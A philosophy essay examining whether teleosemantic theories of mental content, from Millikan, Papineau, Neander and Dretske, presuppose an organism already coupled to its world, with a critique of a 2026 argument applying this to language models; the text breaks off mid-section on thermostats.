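# Whether teleosemantics presupposes an organism already coupled to its world

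## What teleosemantics says and what it is asked to explain

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how one thing can represent another. They hold that what a state represents depends on its function, or on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. A thing's function is what it is for, a notion taken from biology, where the heart's function is to pump blood. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates the approach to the work of the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s.

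Teleosemantics tries to solve an older problem, which is how a physical thing can be about something else. A spoken sentence is a train of sound waves, and a belief, if materialists are right, is an arrangement of neurons. Neither seems capable of being about anything, let alone something distant in space and time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, takes the sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris", which is true if Elvis went there and false if he did not. The sentence seems to get this truth condition from the thoughts of English speakers, who understand it in a certain way. But those thoughts are physical states too, and if each needs a further thought to interpret it, the explanation never ends. Some states must therefore have meaning in their own right, which philosophers call original intentionality. A long tradition holds that consciousness provides it. Papineau rejects that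 answer because states with the same conscious character could have represented something else or nothing at all, and he looks for an explanation in more ordinary natural facts.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave the problem a form that applies to computers. He considered systems that manipulate symbols purely by their shape, and asked how the symbols could have a meaning within the system itself, rather than one that people read into them. He compared the task to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written wholly in Chinese, where each string of characters leads only to other strings and never to an actual horse or river. The standard reply was that symbols acquire their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition.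 He proposed starting with analog traces of sensory input, then adding detectors (mostly learned) for the features that distinguish a horse from anything one might confuse with it, and only then attaching names to the categories. He was trying to explain referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, independently of an outside interpreter.

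The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) says that any such theory must explain both what makes a state a representation and what fixes its content. A state's content is how it presents the world as being, so the state can be correct or incorrect. Explaining how it can be incorrect is the harder part. Suppose that a mental state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now caused the state, the rule implies that the state represents "cat or small fox", and that Joan was right. The same reasoning would make every mistake correct. Appealing to functions could solve this problem, because an item can have a function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has that function, and a brain state might likewise have a function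 that it fails to perform.

### The frog

Philosophers have tested nearly every version of teleosemantics on an example from neurophysiology, the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of a frog's eye, moved small objects over its inner surface with a magnet, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. They found four main groups of fibres, each responding to a different feature of the scene. One group responded strongly to a small dark object with a curved boundary, above all when it moved in jerks, but not to changes in the general light or to the straight edge of a large dark object. These fibres fired when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across a colour photograph of flowers and grass. They did not fire when the researchers moved the photograph alone, or when they fixed the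 object to the photograph and moved the two together.

The frog's behaviour fits the recordings. It leaps at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and it will starve among food that isn't moving.

When an insect crosses a frog's field of view, the fibres fire, the motor system triggers a tongue strike, and the frog swallows the insect. This chain of causes can be described without the word "meaning". Teleosemantics adds the frog's evolutionary history. According to Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies*, frogs whose signals were a more reliable guide to the location of food left more offspring than their rivals, some of whom presumably struck at the wrong things or missed the fly and went hungry. The wiring in a living frog exists because wiring of the same kind fed its ancestors. Feeding the frog is therefore the wiring's selected function, meaning the effect for which selection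 retained or copied earlier items of the same kind.

The signal's function sets a standard for its correctness. The ancestral strikes brought in a meal because there was food where the tongue went. Since the presence of food explains that success, the signal's content, on the most common account, is that there is food here now. When an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the fibres fire and the frog strikes, but it catches lead. This is misrepresentation, which happens when a state occurs but the condition it has the function of indicating does not hold.

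When a frog strikes at a pellet instead of a fly, nothing in the frog has broken down. A physiologist who recorded every neuron during both strikes might find no difference between them. The strike at the pellet is an error only by a standard that depends on what the frog's ancestors ate, which is why most teleosemanticists insist that content depends on history.

Allen sharpens the point by comparing two frogs with identical wiring. One lived before anybody made pellets; the other is its descendant and the first of its line to meet one. Selection has had no time to act on the change, so a theory that bases content on past selection must assign the signal the same content in both frogs. Unlike the fox in Joan's case, the pellet cannot become part of the content merely by triggering the signal. Critics answer that a signal for "food or pellet" would have served the ancestors just as well,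 since without pellets it would have picked out the same things as a signal for "food". Allen responds with an example that doesn't involve pellets. Ancestral ponds surely held other things that triggered the strike but did not nourish, and natural selection does bear on the difference between those things and food. There is a long dispute, though, over whether it bears on that difference closely enough to single out one content.

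Millikan calls the mechanism that generates the state the producer, and the mechanism that uses the state to guide behaviour the consumer. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the system that launches the tongue. Papineau turns this into a schema. A consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. R then represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. For the frog, R is the firing of the fibres, B is the strike, E is a meal, and C is the presence of food within reach.

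The schema fixes the content of R if R is a representation, but it doesn't explain what makes R one. Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* defines a representation in terms of senders and receivers, which are the same as producers and consumers. A state is a representation if it stands between a sender and a receiver, the sender has the function of producing it when a certain condition obtains, and the receiver has the function of acting in a certain way when it occurs.

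The producer and consumer of a signal can belong to different animals. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the monkeys that hear them run into the trees, look up or look down. Papineau holds that the hearers' response fixes the content, so the eagle call would mean "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls (he does not claim that they do). A signal that is usually wrong can still be useful, because a needless glance upwards does a monkey little harm, while an unnoticed eagle may kill it. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of them die without doing so. A function in this sense does not depend on what usually happens. Millikan capitalises "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual". Normal conditions are those that held on the occasions when a mechanism did the thing that preserved its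 kind, however rare those occasions were.

### How a word or a screwdriver gets a function

Millikan's definition of function covers much more than functions conferred by genes, such as those in the frog and monkey examples. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives two conditions, one of which an item must meet to have F as its "proper function", and meeting one is close to sufficient. Under the first, the item is a copy, or a copy of copies, of earlier items that performed F partly because of properties it shares with them, and it exists because they performed F. F is then a direct function of the item. Hearts and instinctive behaviours have direct functions. Under the second, the item is the product of a device that has F as its own function and normally gets F done by making items of this sort. F is then a derived function, which the item gets from the device.

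An octopus example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows both direct and derived functions. The mechanisms that colour the octopus's skin have the direct function of producing camouflage patterns. Its current pattern may be one that no octopus has worn before, in which case the pattern cannot have acquired a function by being a copy of successful ancestors. The pattern still has the function of hiding this octopus against this stretch of seabed, which it derives from the mechanisms that produced it.

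Millikan uses derived functions of this kind to explain how a new representation can have content. One of her favourite examples is the honeybee dance, whose length and direction vary with the distance and direction of nectar. Bees that follow the dance then fly the corresponding distance and direction. Selection favoured the rule that pairs dances with places, so a dance for a meadow that no bee had visited before can be right or wrong, even though that particular dance has no history of success.

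People can also do the copying. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, people keep making screwdrivers because earlier ones turned screws, so turning screws is a screwdriver's direct function. When a carpenter picks one up to drive a particular screw into a particular plank, the carpenter's intention gives it a derived function. Similarly, speakers keep using a word because earlier uses coordinated speaker and hearer to the benefit of both, and this gives the word a function that belongs to no particular person. Each utterance also has the speaker's own purpose, which can differ from the word's function, as it does in sarcasm.

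Other authors count still more processes as selection. Papineau counts learning as a source of functions, and Fred Dretske counts conditioning. Justin Garson argues that the survival of some items while others disappear is enough for selection, even if nothing copies the survivors. On that view, the connections between neurons that persist as a brain develops would count as selected.

Millikan defends the appeal to history chiefly by pointing to defective items. Robert Cummins had proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Millikan replies that, by this standard, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, although they have no purpose, while a heart too diseased to pump and a can opener that will not open any can have lost their functions. A historical definition avoids these unwanted results. It also implies that if a perfect double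 of a living person formed by chance, the thing in its chest would have no function. Many people find this hard to believe, but Millikan accepts it.

### The main versions

Teleosemanticists agree that functions fix content, but they disagree about which functions do so and how a mechanism must interact with the world to have them.

Millikan and Papineau start from how a signal's consumer uses it. For Millikan, a signal's content is the condition the signal must correspond to for the consumer to do its job in the Normal way. The job of the frog's prey-catching system is to feed the frog, so the signal represents frog food. Papineau originally began with desires, taking a desire's content to be the effect for which selection favoured it. On his account, a belief is true in whatever condition guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it combines with. His schema of R, B,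 E and C later extended the account to creatures too simple to have beliefs or desires.

Dretske and Karen Neander start from the producer of a representation and the information that its states carry. In Dretske's strict sense, a state indicates a condition when, under the right background circumstances, the probability of the condition given the state is one. Indication can therefore never be false, but a state that has the *function* of indicating something can fail to indicate it. Dretske counts states with this function as representations, though he came to think that determinate content also requires a capacity to learn. Neander asks what selection has shaped a sensory system to respond to. The frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so on her account the eye's signal represents something small, dark and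 moving.

On Neander's account, the frog therefore makes no mistake about the pellet, which is small, dark and moving. Her examples of error are frogs that snap at the experimenter's hand or their own limbs after damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain. The frog that snaps at a pellet is the standard example of misrepresentation, but it is an example only if we already accept that a representation's content is determined by its consumer, the system that uses it.

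Each side has a serious argument. Millikan objects to Dretske that a function is an effect, whereas whether a sign carries information depends on how the sign came about, and a thing's cause cannot be one of its effects. Neander avoids this objection by assigning the function to the visual system rather than the signal. Responding to certain causes is something a system does, and selection can favour a system for doing it. She also argues that scientists need her kind of content to explain what a frog can see. Lettvin and colleagues offer some support to both sides. They named each group of fibres after the visible feature that excited it most, so the fibres in the photograph experiment became "convexity detectors", but they also admitted that they were tempted to call those fibres "bug perceivers".

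Nicholas Shea takes two things as basic. The first is a task function, an outcome that a system brings about from varied inputs and in varied circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised this outcome. The second is a relation between the system's inner components and its surroundings that the system exploits to bring the outcome about, such as a correlation or a structural correspondence like the one between a map and a town. Shea does not rely on a clean division between producer and consumer, which is an advantage with brains because their connections run in every direction.

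### Explaining a connection or starting from one

Papineau claims that if interpreting a state means acting on it rather than having further thoughts about it, then "we explain representation without presupposing it". This looks right as an answer to the regress of interpretation. A tongue strike can hit or miss without having content of its own, so the frog's motor system can fill the interpreter's role without needing an interpreter itself.

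But much was already in place before the account mentioned function: the fibres fired at moving specks, the tongue went to where the specks were, and frogs ate or went hungry as a result. Millikan's definition requires earlier items that actually performed F, and Shea's requires relations that are there to exploit. Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary, has neither. Harnad objected that the phrase "in the right way" took for granted what needed explaining. One can make a similar objection to teleosemantics, as in a 2026 argument that confines the theory to organisms already coupled to their surroundings. Defenders can reply that natural selection shaped the frog's eye and tongue in the first place, so the history that fixes the signal's content may also be the history of how the signal came to depend on flies. This leaves open whether a theory of this kind explains how a state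 becomes connected to the world, or starts from an existing connection and adds a standard of correctness.

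## The argument that the theory presupposes a coupled organism

Florin Cojocariu, a master's student in analytic philosophy at the University of Bucharest, stated this objection explicitly in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026). The paper belongs to a 2023 issue of the *Romanian Journal of Analytic Philosophy*, but the journal posted it on 11 May 2026, so it can reply to work from 2025.

That work is Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2025), which applies teleosemantics to language models, programs trained on text to produce more text. It argues that a model's internal states can be about the world if they carry information about worldly things and if training selected them for doing so. Cojocariu accepts the teleosemantic description of the frog as far as it goes. His complaint is that the description works for the frog because of something that nobody had needed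 to mention. His argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Teleosemantics earned its credibility on creatures without language, such as frogs, bees and bacteria that steer by magnetic fields.
2. In these creatures three things coincide: selection takes place in the world itself, the standard of success comes from the creature's own life, and success means survival.
3. Because the three always coincided, no teleosemanticist had to state them, although the theory's explanations relied on them.
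4. In a language model the three come apart. Selection works on text, the people who rate the model's answers supply the standard, and success means producing suitable language.
5. The theory's description still fits the model, because it is too abstract to distinguish direct contact with the world from patterns inherited through text.
6. The grounding does not come with the description, since the model lacks the contact that the frog had before anyone described it.
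7. Teleosemantics therefore presupposes an organism already coupled to its world, and redescribes that coupling in terms of correctness and error.

Cojocariu calls the unstated requirement a scope condition, meaning that a system must meet it before the theory can explain anything about that system. The condition is that selection happens in the medium the organism's states carry information about, and that the organism is in contact with that medium. The frog meets this condition because the flies that set off its signal are the same sort of thing that fed its ancestors.

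The step from the second premise to the third needs support. The creatures in the standard examples share many features besides these three, such as being made of cells, and a theory doesn't depend on every feature its examples share. Cojocariu supports the step by comparing the frog's signal with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nobody thinks they have content. He argues that the frog's signal differs because its information is useful to a creature that can die of its mistakes. If he is right, survival is part of the explanation of content and not just a feature of the examples.

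But Millikan's definition already separates the two cases without mentioning survival. Frogs have their wiring because it helped earlier frogs catch food, but the information that earlier rings carried about age doesn't explain why trees grow rings. Like the frog's wiring, a screwdriver passes this test, even though nothing is at stake for it. So the tree rings support requiring that a function be selected for an effect, which teleosemanticists already require. They don't show that the effect must be the survival of the thing that has the function.

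The three factors also coincide less neatly in animals than Cojocariu supposes. He writes that in biological cases the organism whose states have content is the same organism whose survival determines what is selected. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, describe one of Millikan's favourite examples, the beaver that slaps its tail on the water when there is danger. The function of the slap is to help the beavers that hear it escape. Worker honeybees are an even harder case, because most of them never reproduce, and selection acts on their dances through the queen and her offspring. Cojocariu could reply that the beavers of a colony, or the bees of a hive, share one environment and one fate. That seems fair, but then the factors coincide in the group or lineage, whereas the argument began with a single body in contact with its world.

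### Three claims in one conclusion

The conclusion that teleosemantics "presupposes" a coupled organism can mean at least three things, and Cojocariu asserts all of them.

The argument that teleosemantics presupposes a coupled organism can make three different claims. The first is that teleosemantics does not explain how any system came to be in contact with its world. The second is that the theory applies only to systems that are already in contact with their world. The third is that the coupling by itself is the grounding, and functions contribute nothing to it. Cojocariu makes the third claim in a footnote, where he says the frog's bodily connection to the fly is prior to the teleosemantic description and independent of it. He calls such a connection "basic grounding". He thinks a cat tracking a mouse has it, though the cat has no language and nothing in its mind is true or false. Here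 he sides with the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that minds without language have no content.

A theory that does not explain how something arose is not thereby limited to cases where it arose in a particular way. An account of how a heart circulates blood does not explain how hearts evolved, and it would apply just as well to a heart grown in a laboratory. Teleosemantics could likewise leave out how states first came to depend on the world and still apply to any system whose states have the right functions.

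A theory that applies only to coupled organisms doesn't have to identify content with coupling either. A theory of reading may apply only to people who can see or feel the page, but seeing a page is not reading it. Coupling might likewise be necessary for content, with functions supplying the rest. On the common account of the frog that mistakes a lead pellet for a fly, something besides coupling seems to be needed. The frog is in equally good contact with both, since light from each reaches its eye and its tongue can reach either one. So its present contact with them doesn't make the fly the right target and the pellet the wrong one.

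Cojocariu has a partial answer, because he counts evolutionary history as part of the frog's coupling to the fly. That history does distinguish flies from pellets, but Millikan's theory uses it for the same purpose, so a coupling that includes it is not independent of the teleosemantic account.

The three claims also have different consequences for language models. If teleosemantics just doesn't address origins, nothing follows about which systems it covers. If coupling is the grounding, then functions explain the frog's grounding no better than a model's, and the comparison of frog and model in the second, third and fourth premises is unnecessary. Only the restriction claim would put language models outside a theory that works for frogs, and it rests on the third premise, which has the least support of the premises.

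### Four ways to leave something unexplained

Every theory takes something for granted, so it matters what kind of fault, if any, this charge identifies. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes four cases:

- **Ordinary incompleteness:** a theory does not explain something outside its intended domain.
- **Scope limitation:** a theory explicitly confines itself to part of what one might want explained.
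- **Explanatory dependence:** a theory's explanations succeed only under certain conditions, and the theory does not explain those conditions.
- **Vicious presupposition:** the conditions on which the explanation depends already belong to the thing it is supposed to explain.

Wu uses these categories to discuss representation genesis, the first appearance of representing states in a system that had none. Wu writes REP(O) for the statement that a feature O of the system's organisation belongs to the representing side of that change. An explanation of how a system first acquired a representation R has a problem if it relies on a concept that can explain this only when the system already has such a feature O, where O is distinct from R and the explanation cannot derive O from non-representational features. If the unexplained conditions are not representational, the explanation has only explanatory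 dependence.

Wu illustrates the point with genetics. Classical geneticists took the gene for granted when they explained patterns of inheritance, and its chemical explanation came later from outside their field. This did no harm, because they were not trying to explain the gene itself. It would have been a problem if someone had invoked genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared.

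On this classification, the silence claim describes ordinary incompleteness, or a scope limitation where a teleosemanticist has openly set origins aside, as Wu reports Millikan did in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004). Neither incompleteness nor limited scope is a fault in a theory of what fixes content.

The restriction claim describes explanatory dependence. Cojocariu's scope condition is not a scope limitation in Wu's sense, since his point is that nobody announced it. In the frog's case, the theory presupposes the chain of causes from speck to meal, which one can describe without using the notions of truth and error. Cojocariu cannot consistently deny this, because he insists that basic grounding comes before content. By his own account, then, it is not circular to explain content by starting from coupling.

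Teleosemantics risks circularity only if the identity claim is true, so that coupling is grounding, and the theory is meant to explain grounding rather than content. A theory that started from coupling would then assume what it was meant to explain. This problem applies more to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who use teleosemantics to explain referential grounding, than to Millikan or Papineau, who mainly asked how a physical state can be correct or incorrect. Coelho Mollo and Millière can still reject the identity claim, and the argument from the three coinciding factors gives them no reason to accept it.

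Wu argues that teleosemantics, as an explanation of the first representations, viciously presupposes a consumer that already makes organised use of a state. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no prior representation.

### What content consists in and how it arises

The usual defence against a complaint about origins is that saying what something is differs from saying where it came from. Chemists could establish that water is H2O without knowing how the Earth got its oceans. Millikan likewise compares her definition of function to the identification of water with "HOH" or of gold with the element of atomic number 79. She offers it as a theoretical definition, not as an analysis of what people have in mind when they use the word. If teleosemantics tells us in this sense what content consists in, it doesn't also have to explain where content came from.

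The defence is less simple for teleosemantics than for chemistry, however. Hydrogen and oxygen that combined a second ago are water, whatever happened to them before. But Millikan accepts that the heart of an accidental double has no function, and she begins *On Swampkinds* with a passage in which the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. Davidson doesn't see how the replica could mean anything by the sounds it makes, because it has never encountered the things it seems to talk about. On a theory like Millikan's, a state's having content consists partly in how the state arose, so her defenders can't set the past aside as a chemist can.

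A theory that defines something partly by its history does not have to explain all of that history. A sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, so an identical burn from a lamp is not one, but a doctor can say what a sunburn is without explaining how the sun formed. Similarly, Millikan's definition of a direct function does not cover how the earliest item came to have the effect F. Since that item was not a copy of anything that had already performed F, F was not yet its function in this sense. For example, a mutation could have produced a nerve that happened to fire when food was near. On this theory, the nerve would have helped to feed its owner without yet representing anything. Taking the nerve's initial connection to food for granted looks like explanatory dependence, at least as far as function is concerned.

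The historical element also gives teleosemantics part of an account of origins, which the chemistry of water lacks. The wiring acquires its function once selection has kept it because of the meals it brought in. If grounding requires a function, then Cojocariu's claim that the theory offers no account of what makes grounding possible is too strong. A teleosemanticist can say roughly when functions begin, though not why the first successes occurred.

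Contact with the world also doesn't seem to be an invisible precondition of the theory, because Millikan's definition requires that earlier items "have actually performed F", and the frog's ancestors could not have caught flies without being in contact with them. The definition doesn't require F to contribute to the item's own survival, or rule out text as a link between a state and the thing it is about. If Cojocariu wants these further conditions, he has to argue for them, and his argument for treating them as tacit parts of the theory depends heavily on the theory's history.

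### Whether teleosemantics began with creatures that have no language

Cojocariu writes that teleosemantics earned its credibility "entirely on pre-verbal systems". He cites Dretske's 1988 book and Millikan's 1989 paper "Biosemantics". Both came after Millikan's first book, which starts from language.

Millikan (1984), in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, applies one general theory of function to bodily organs, behaviour, customs and representations both inside and outside the head. She begins by supposing that a device of natural language normally continues to spread only because it has served some stable function, and that speakers keep producing it only as long as their "cooperating partners" keep reacting to it in stable ways. She derives her notion of proper function from these two suppositions about language, then applies it to words and sentences. She had already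 published "An Evolutionist Approach to Language", the first article listed on her CV, in 1979.

The book's third chapter deals with grammatical mood. According to the summary in *The Language–Thought Partnership*, the function of indicative sentences is to produce true beliefs in hearers, that of imperatives is to get hearers to comply, and that of questions is to get true answers. Millikan also looks beyond simple creatures in "Biosemantics". According to a set of lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, she proposes that selection gave human beings devices whose function is to consume language.

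Ryder and colleagues call it a caricature to suppose that Millikan's theory applies only to frogs snapping at flies. They also report that she set out to explain truth conditions in language, and that the application to simple systems was an unintended by-product. This account of the theory's origins is Millikan's own recollection, in a volume whose editors admire her work, but it is consistent with the order of her publications.

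Cojocariu might answer that a theory can begin with language and still persuade people through examples about frogs, which have certainly had more attention than the imperative mood. Yet some critics find the simple organisms the least persuasive cases. In *Millikan and Her Critics*, Michael Rescorla argues that scientists do not need truth conditions to explain what bees and bacteria do, whereas psychologists do need them. Millikan replies that much of her work tries to show that there is no such gulf. Whichever of them is right, the animal cases were not an agreed success that she later extended to words.

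Language also raises a difficulty for Cojocariu's claim that language models are the first systems in which his three factors occur separately. On Millikan's account, speakers copy words, which have no body or life of their own. A word's standard of success comes from the people who use it, and it succeeds when speaker and hearer coordinate, whether or not anybody's survival is at issue. The standard is "borrowed" in much the way that Cojocariu says a language model's is, and words were one of the theory's original cases.

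In his view, human language developed for warning, teaching and using tools, and it gets its norms from the bodily needs behind these activities. When a child learns the word "hot", he writes, the pressure comes from the burn. This is plausible for "hot", but it is harder to find a bodily need that keeps people using "Tuesday" or "Elvis Presley" correctly. Other people may well correct those who misuse these words, though.

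The historical premise is therefore false as Cojocariu states it, but a weaker version still holds. In Millikan's examples, language users, like the frogs and bees, are living creatures in contact with their surroundings. That contact varies widely. A fly in front of a frog controls the firing of the frog's optic nerve from moment to moment, while most people who can talk about Elvis Presley never met him.

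## What "already coupled" can mean

Cojocariu includes sensory transduction, motor readiness and evolutionary history in the frog's coupling to the fly. Elsewhere in the paper, he also says that an organism risks death when it gets things wrong, and he calls grounding "a phenomenological achievement of organisms", which brings in experience. A thing can have some of these relations without the others, so at least five need separate names.

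| Sense of coupling | Definition | A case that has it | A case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation | A state varies with a condition | A tree's rings and its age | A stopped clock and the time |
| Real-time control | The condition controls the state from moment to moment, through the senses | A passing fly and the firing of a frog's optic nerve | A tree's inner rings, which today's weather cannot alter |
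| Feedback | What the system does changes what it senses next | A cat chasing a mouse | A flower that closes when the air cools and leaves the air just as cold |
| Stakes | The system itself stands to gain or lose | A bacterium that dies in the wrong water | A thermostat, which is no worse off in a cold room |
| Felt encounter | The creature experiences its meeting with the thing | A child who burns a hand on a stove | A smoke alarm in a burning kitchen |

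A hungry frog watching a fly plausibly has all five kinds of coupling, at least if frogs feel anything, so this example can't show which of them teleosemantics relies on. Examples that have some kinds and lack others are more useful.

### How much correlation a representation needs

Covariation is far too common to make something a representation. Hutto and Myin take this to be a serious problem for teleosemantics, because they think the theory would have to construct content out of covariation. Mann and Pain agree that covariation isn't content, but reply that Hutto and Myin ignore the difference between natural covariation and a mapping that a function defines.

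The honeybee dance illustrates that difference. Suppose a parasite makes every bee in a hive dance ten degrees to the left of the nectar. The dances still covary perfectly with the nectar's position, and a beekeeper who knew about the parasite could use them to find the flowers. But the bees that follow the dances fly to the wrong place, because their responses evolved to fit the old pairing of dances with directions. Judged by that pairing, every dance is wrong. A tree can't make a mistake like this, even if it fails to lay down a ring in a bad year and a forester who counts the rings gets its age wrong.

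Teleosemanticists disagree about how much covariation a representation needs in addition to a function. Dretske requires the most, because indication in his sense allows no exceptions under the right background circumstances, and a state presumably gets its function from earlier states that met this standard.

Millikan requires much less, because a function in her sense does not depend on what usually happens. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) adds the example of the eyeblink reflex, which spread because it occasionally keeps something out of the eye, no matter how often the eye blinks needlessly.

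This shows only that a correlation can be weak. Even if nine warnings in ten are false, danger may still be somewhat more likely when there is a warning than when there isn't. But Millikan also discusses someone's belief that persimmons cure mumps. If they don't, no such belief has ever been true, so the belief can't have varied with the condition it represents. Its function is derived from the mechanisms that form and use beliefs, so those mechanisms, rather than the belief itself, need a record of success.

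Shea argues that this is too permissive. If a signal's being true just means that the conditions for a successful response hold, its truth seems to explain little about why the response succeeded. He therefore wants simple representations to carry correlational information as well. Millikan rejects this addition and argues that truth can explain success without any mention of information. She does think that simple representational systems need a supply of information, but she describes it as "locally recurrent", so it need not consist of the correlations that Shea asks for.

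### The magnetotactic bacterium

Some ocean bacteria need water with little oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, whose attraction to magnetic north leads the bacteria down into the oxygen-poor sediment on the ocean floor. Dretske chose them because he was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", an error that didn't depend on a human interpreter. A bar magnet seems to cause such an error. If an experimenter holds it in the right place, the bacteria swim upwards and die.

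Whether the bacteria have made a mistake depends on what the pull of the magnetosomes represents. If it represents the direction of the local magnetic field, it is still correct, because the bar magnet has changed that direction, but if it represents the direction of oxygen-free water, it is wrong. Dretske concluded that the function of the magnetosomes doesn't determine which of these the pull represents. Magnetosomes indicate oxygen-free water by indicating magnetic north, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

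Giving the bacterium a second detector wouldn't solve this problem. If it could also find the sediment by sensing light, its state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". To solve the problem, Dretske in 1986 required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. There would then be no fixed list of nearer things for the state to indicate instead. Under this requirement the bacterium's state has no determinate content, which may be acceptable, but the states of innate perceptual systems seem to have none either. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped this as a general requirement.

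Millikan settles the question by asking what the consumer needs. The consumer here is the bacterium's means of swimming, which will do its job if the pull is towards oxygen-free water, whether or not that is also north. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* summarise her answer as being that the magnetosomes direct the bacterium away from oxygen.

Neander's approach to the frog suggests the opposite answer. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) examines Neander's condition that a state must have the function of being caused by what it represents. The magnetic field turns the magnetosomes and oxygen doesn't, so under this condition they would represent the magnetic field, if a bacterium has anything that counts as a sensory system.

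Neander can explain how a state represents something beyond its nearest cause. When someone looks at a chair, the chair reflects light, which forms a pattern on the retina and so affects the visual system. On her account, the visual state represents the chair because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. This doesn't help with the bacterium, because the lack of oxygen isn't one of the causes that turn the magnets. It only lies in the same direction as north. Human vision may be similar in some respects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Ganson objects that we judge distance partly from cues that are statistically but not causally related to it. If he is right, a strict causal requirement is too strong even for ordinary perception.

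The example also creates a difficulty for Cojocariu, who includes these bacteria among the creatures on which teleosemantics earned its credibility. He explains the frog's real-time coupling with the test "remove the fly, the firing stops". The bacterium fails the equivalent test for oxygen-free water, because its magnetosomes would go on pulling it down even if someone pumped oxygen into the sediment. The magnetic field controls the bacterium's direction, but the bacterium has no stake in the field direction for its own sake. Its life depends instead on the oxygen level, which has no control over the magnetosomes' state. So whether the magnetosomes represent the field direction or oxygen-free water, one of the standard examples lacks the combination of control and stakes that is supposed to explain why the theory works.

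### Contents that the senses cannot detect

The philosopher Paul Pietroski's example is harder to dismiss as a borderline case than the bacterium, because it involves something more like a mind. He imagined creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

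On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state represents a place without snorf. Pietroski finds this hard to accept, since a living kimu may never have seen a snorf and would follow a red flag into a crowd of them. Millikan accepts the result and asks how else a tortoise could think that there is "chow this way", given that it can't see nutritional value. The tortoise seems the easier case, because it at least eats what it finds. On Neander's theory, the kimu's brain state represents just that something is red, which is the content Pietroski wanted.

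In Millikan's later work, though, the benefit to the consumer doesn't alone determine what a signal represents. She also puts a condition on the producer's sensitivity to the world, which answers the argument that a frog's signal represents uninfected food because a diseased fly might kill the frog. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her reply, the signal could have that content only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to some nearer sign that a fly was free of infection, and there is no such sign. Magnetic north could meet the condition for the bacterium because it is a usable sign of where the oxygen-free water lies, so the water itself doesn't have to act on the magnetosomes.

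### The desert ant's way home

Desert ants look for food along winding paths, then run back to the nest in a nearly straight line. They do this by path integration, which means keeping a running estimate of their distance and direction from the nest as they walk, using the sky as a compass. If an experimenter picks up an ant that is about to go home and puts it down somewhere else, it runs in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken it home from where it was picked up. It then starts searching for the nest there.

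The sky and the ant's own movements, not the nest, control this estimate in real time. The estimate would be the same even if someone had dug up the nest ten minutes earlier. Even so, the displaced ant looks like a clear case of misrepresentation. It goes to the wrong place because its estimate of the nest's position is wrong.

Consumer-based versions of teleosemantics can explain this easily. Earlier generations of ants got home when their estimates matched the nest's position, so the estimate is supposed to match it. Dretske could treat the absence of interfering experimenters as one of the background circumstances his definition allows. Neander offers her causal condition as an account of sensory perception, so she isn't committed to applying it to the ant's estimate. She would need some such limit anyway, because tomorrow doesn't cause people's thoughts about it.

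Millikan herself uses the similar example of honeybees. She cites evidence that bees carry a map of their surroundings in their heads, and that a bee following a dance marks the nectar's position on this map. The mark guides the bee to nectar it cannot yet see or smell.

Cojocariu could reply that the ant has been in contact with the nest because it set out from there. But he distinguishes "causal ancestry" from "causal coupling" and insists that only coupling gives the frog what it has. When the ant is far from home, the nest is part of the ancestry of its estimate. He could say instead that the ant is coupled to the nest because it will soon either find the nest or fail to. This seems more promising, but it makes the success of the ant's actions the test and gives up the requirement that the thing represented control the state.

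If teleosemantics required the represented thing to control each representation directly through the senses in real time, it would exclude much of what cognitive scientists study. Artiga points out that many cognitive representations have no direct connection to either environmental input or behaviour. He considers this a problem for the simple model of one sender and one receiver, and uses more complex models of signalling to address it.

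### The thermostat and the saucepan lid

A thermostat fits the description of real-time control better than the ant's estimate does, and it also has feedback. The room's temperature operates its switch, the switch turns on a heater, and the heater changes the temperature the thermostat registers next.

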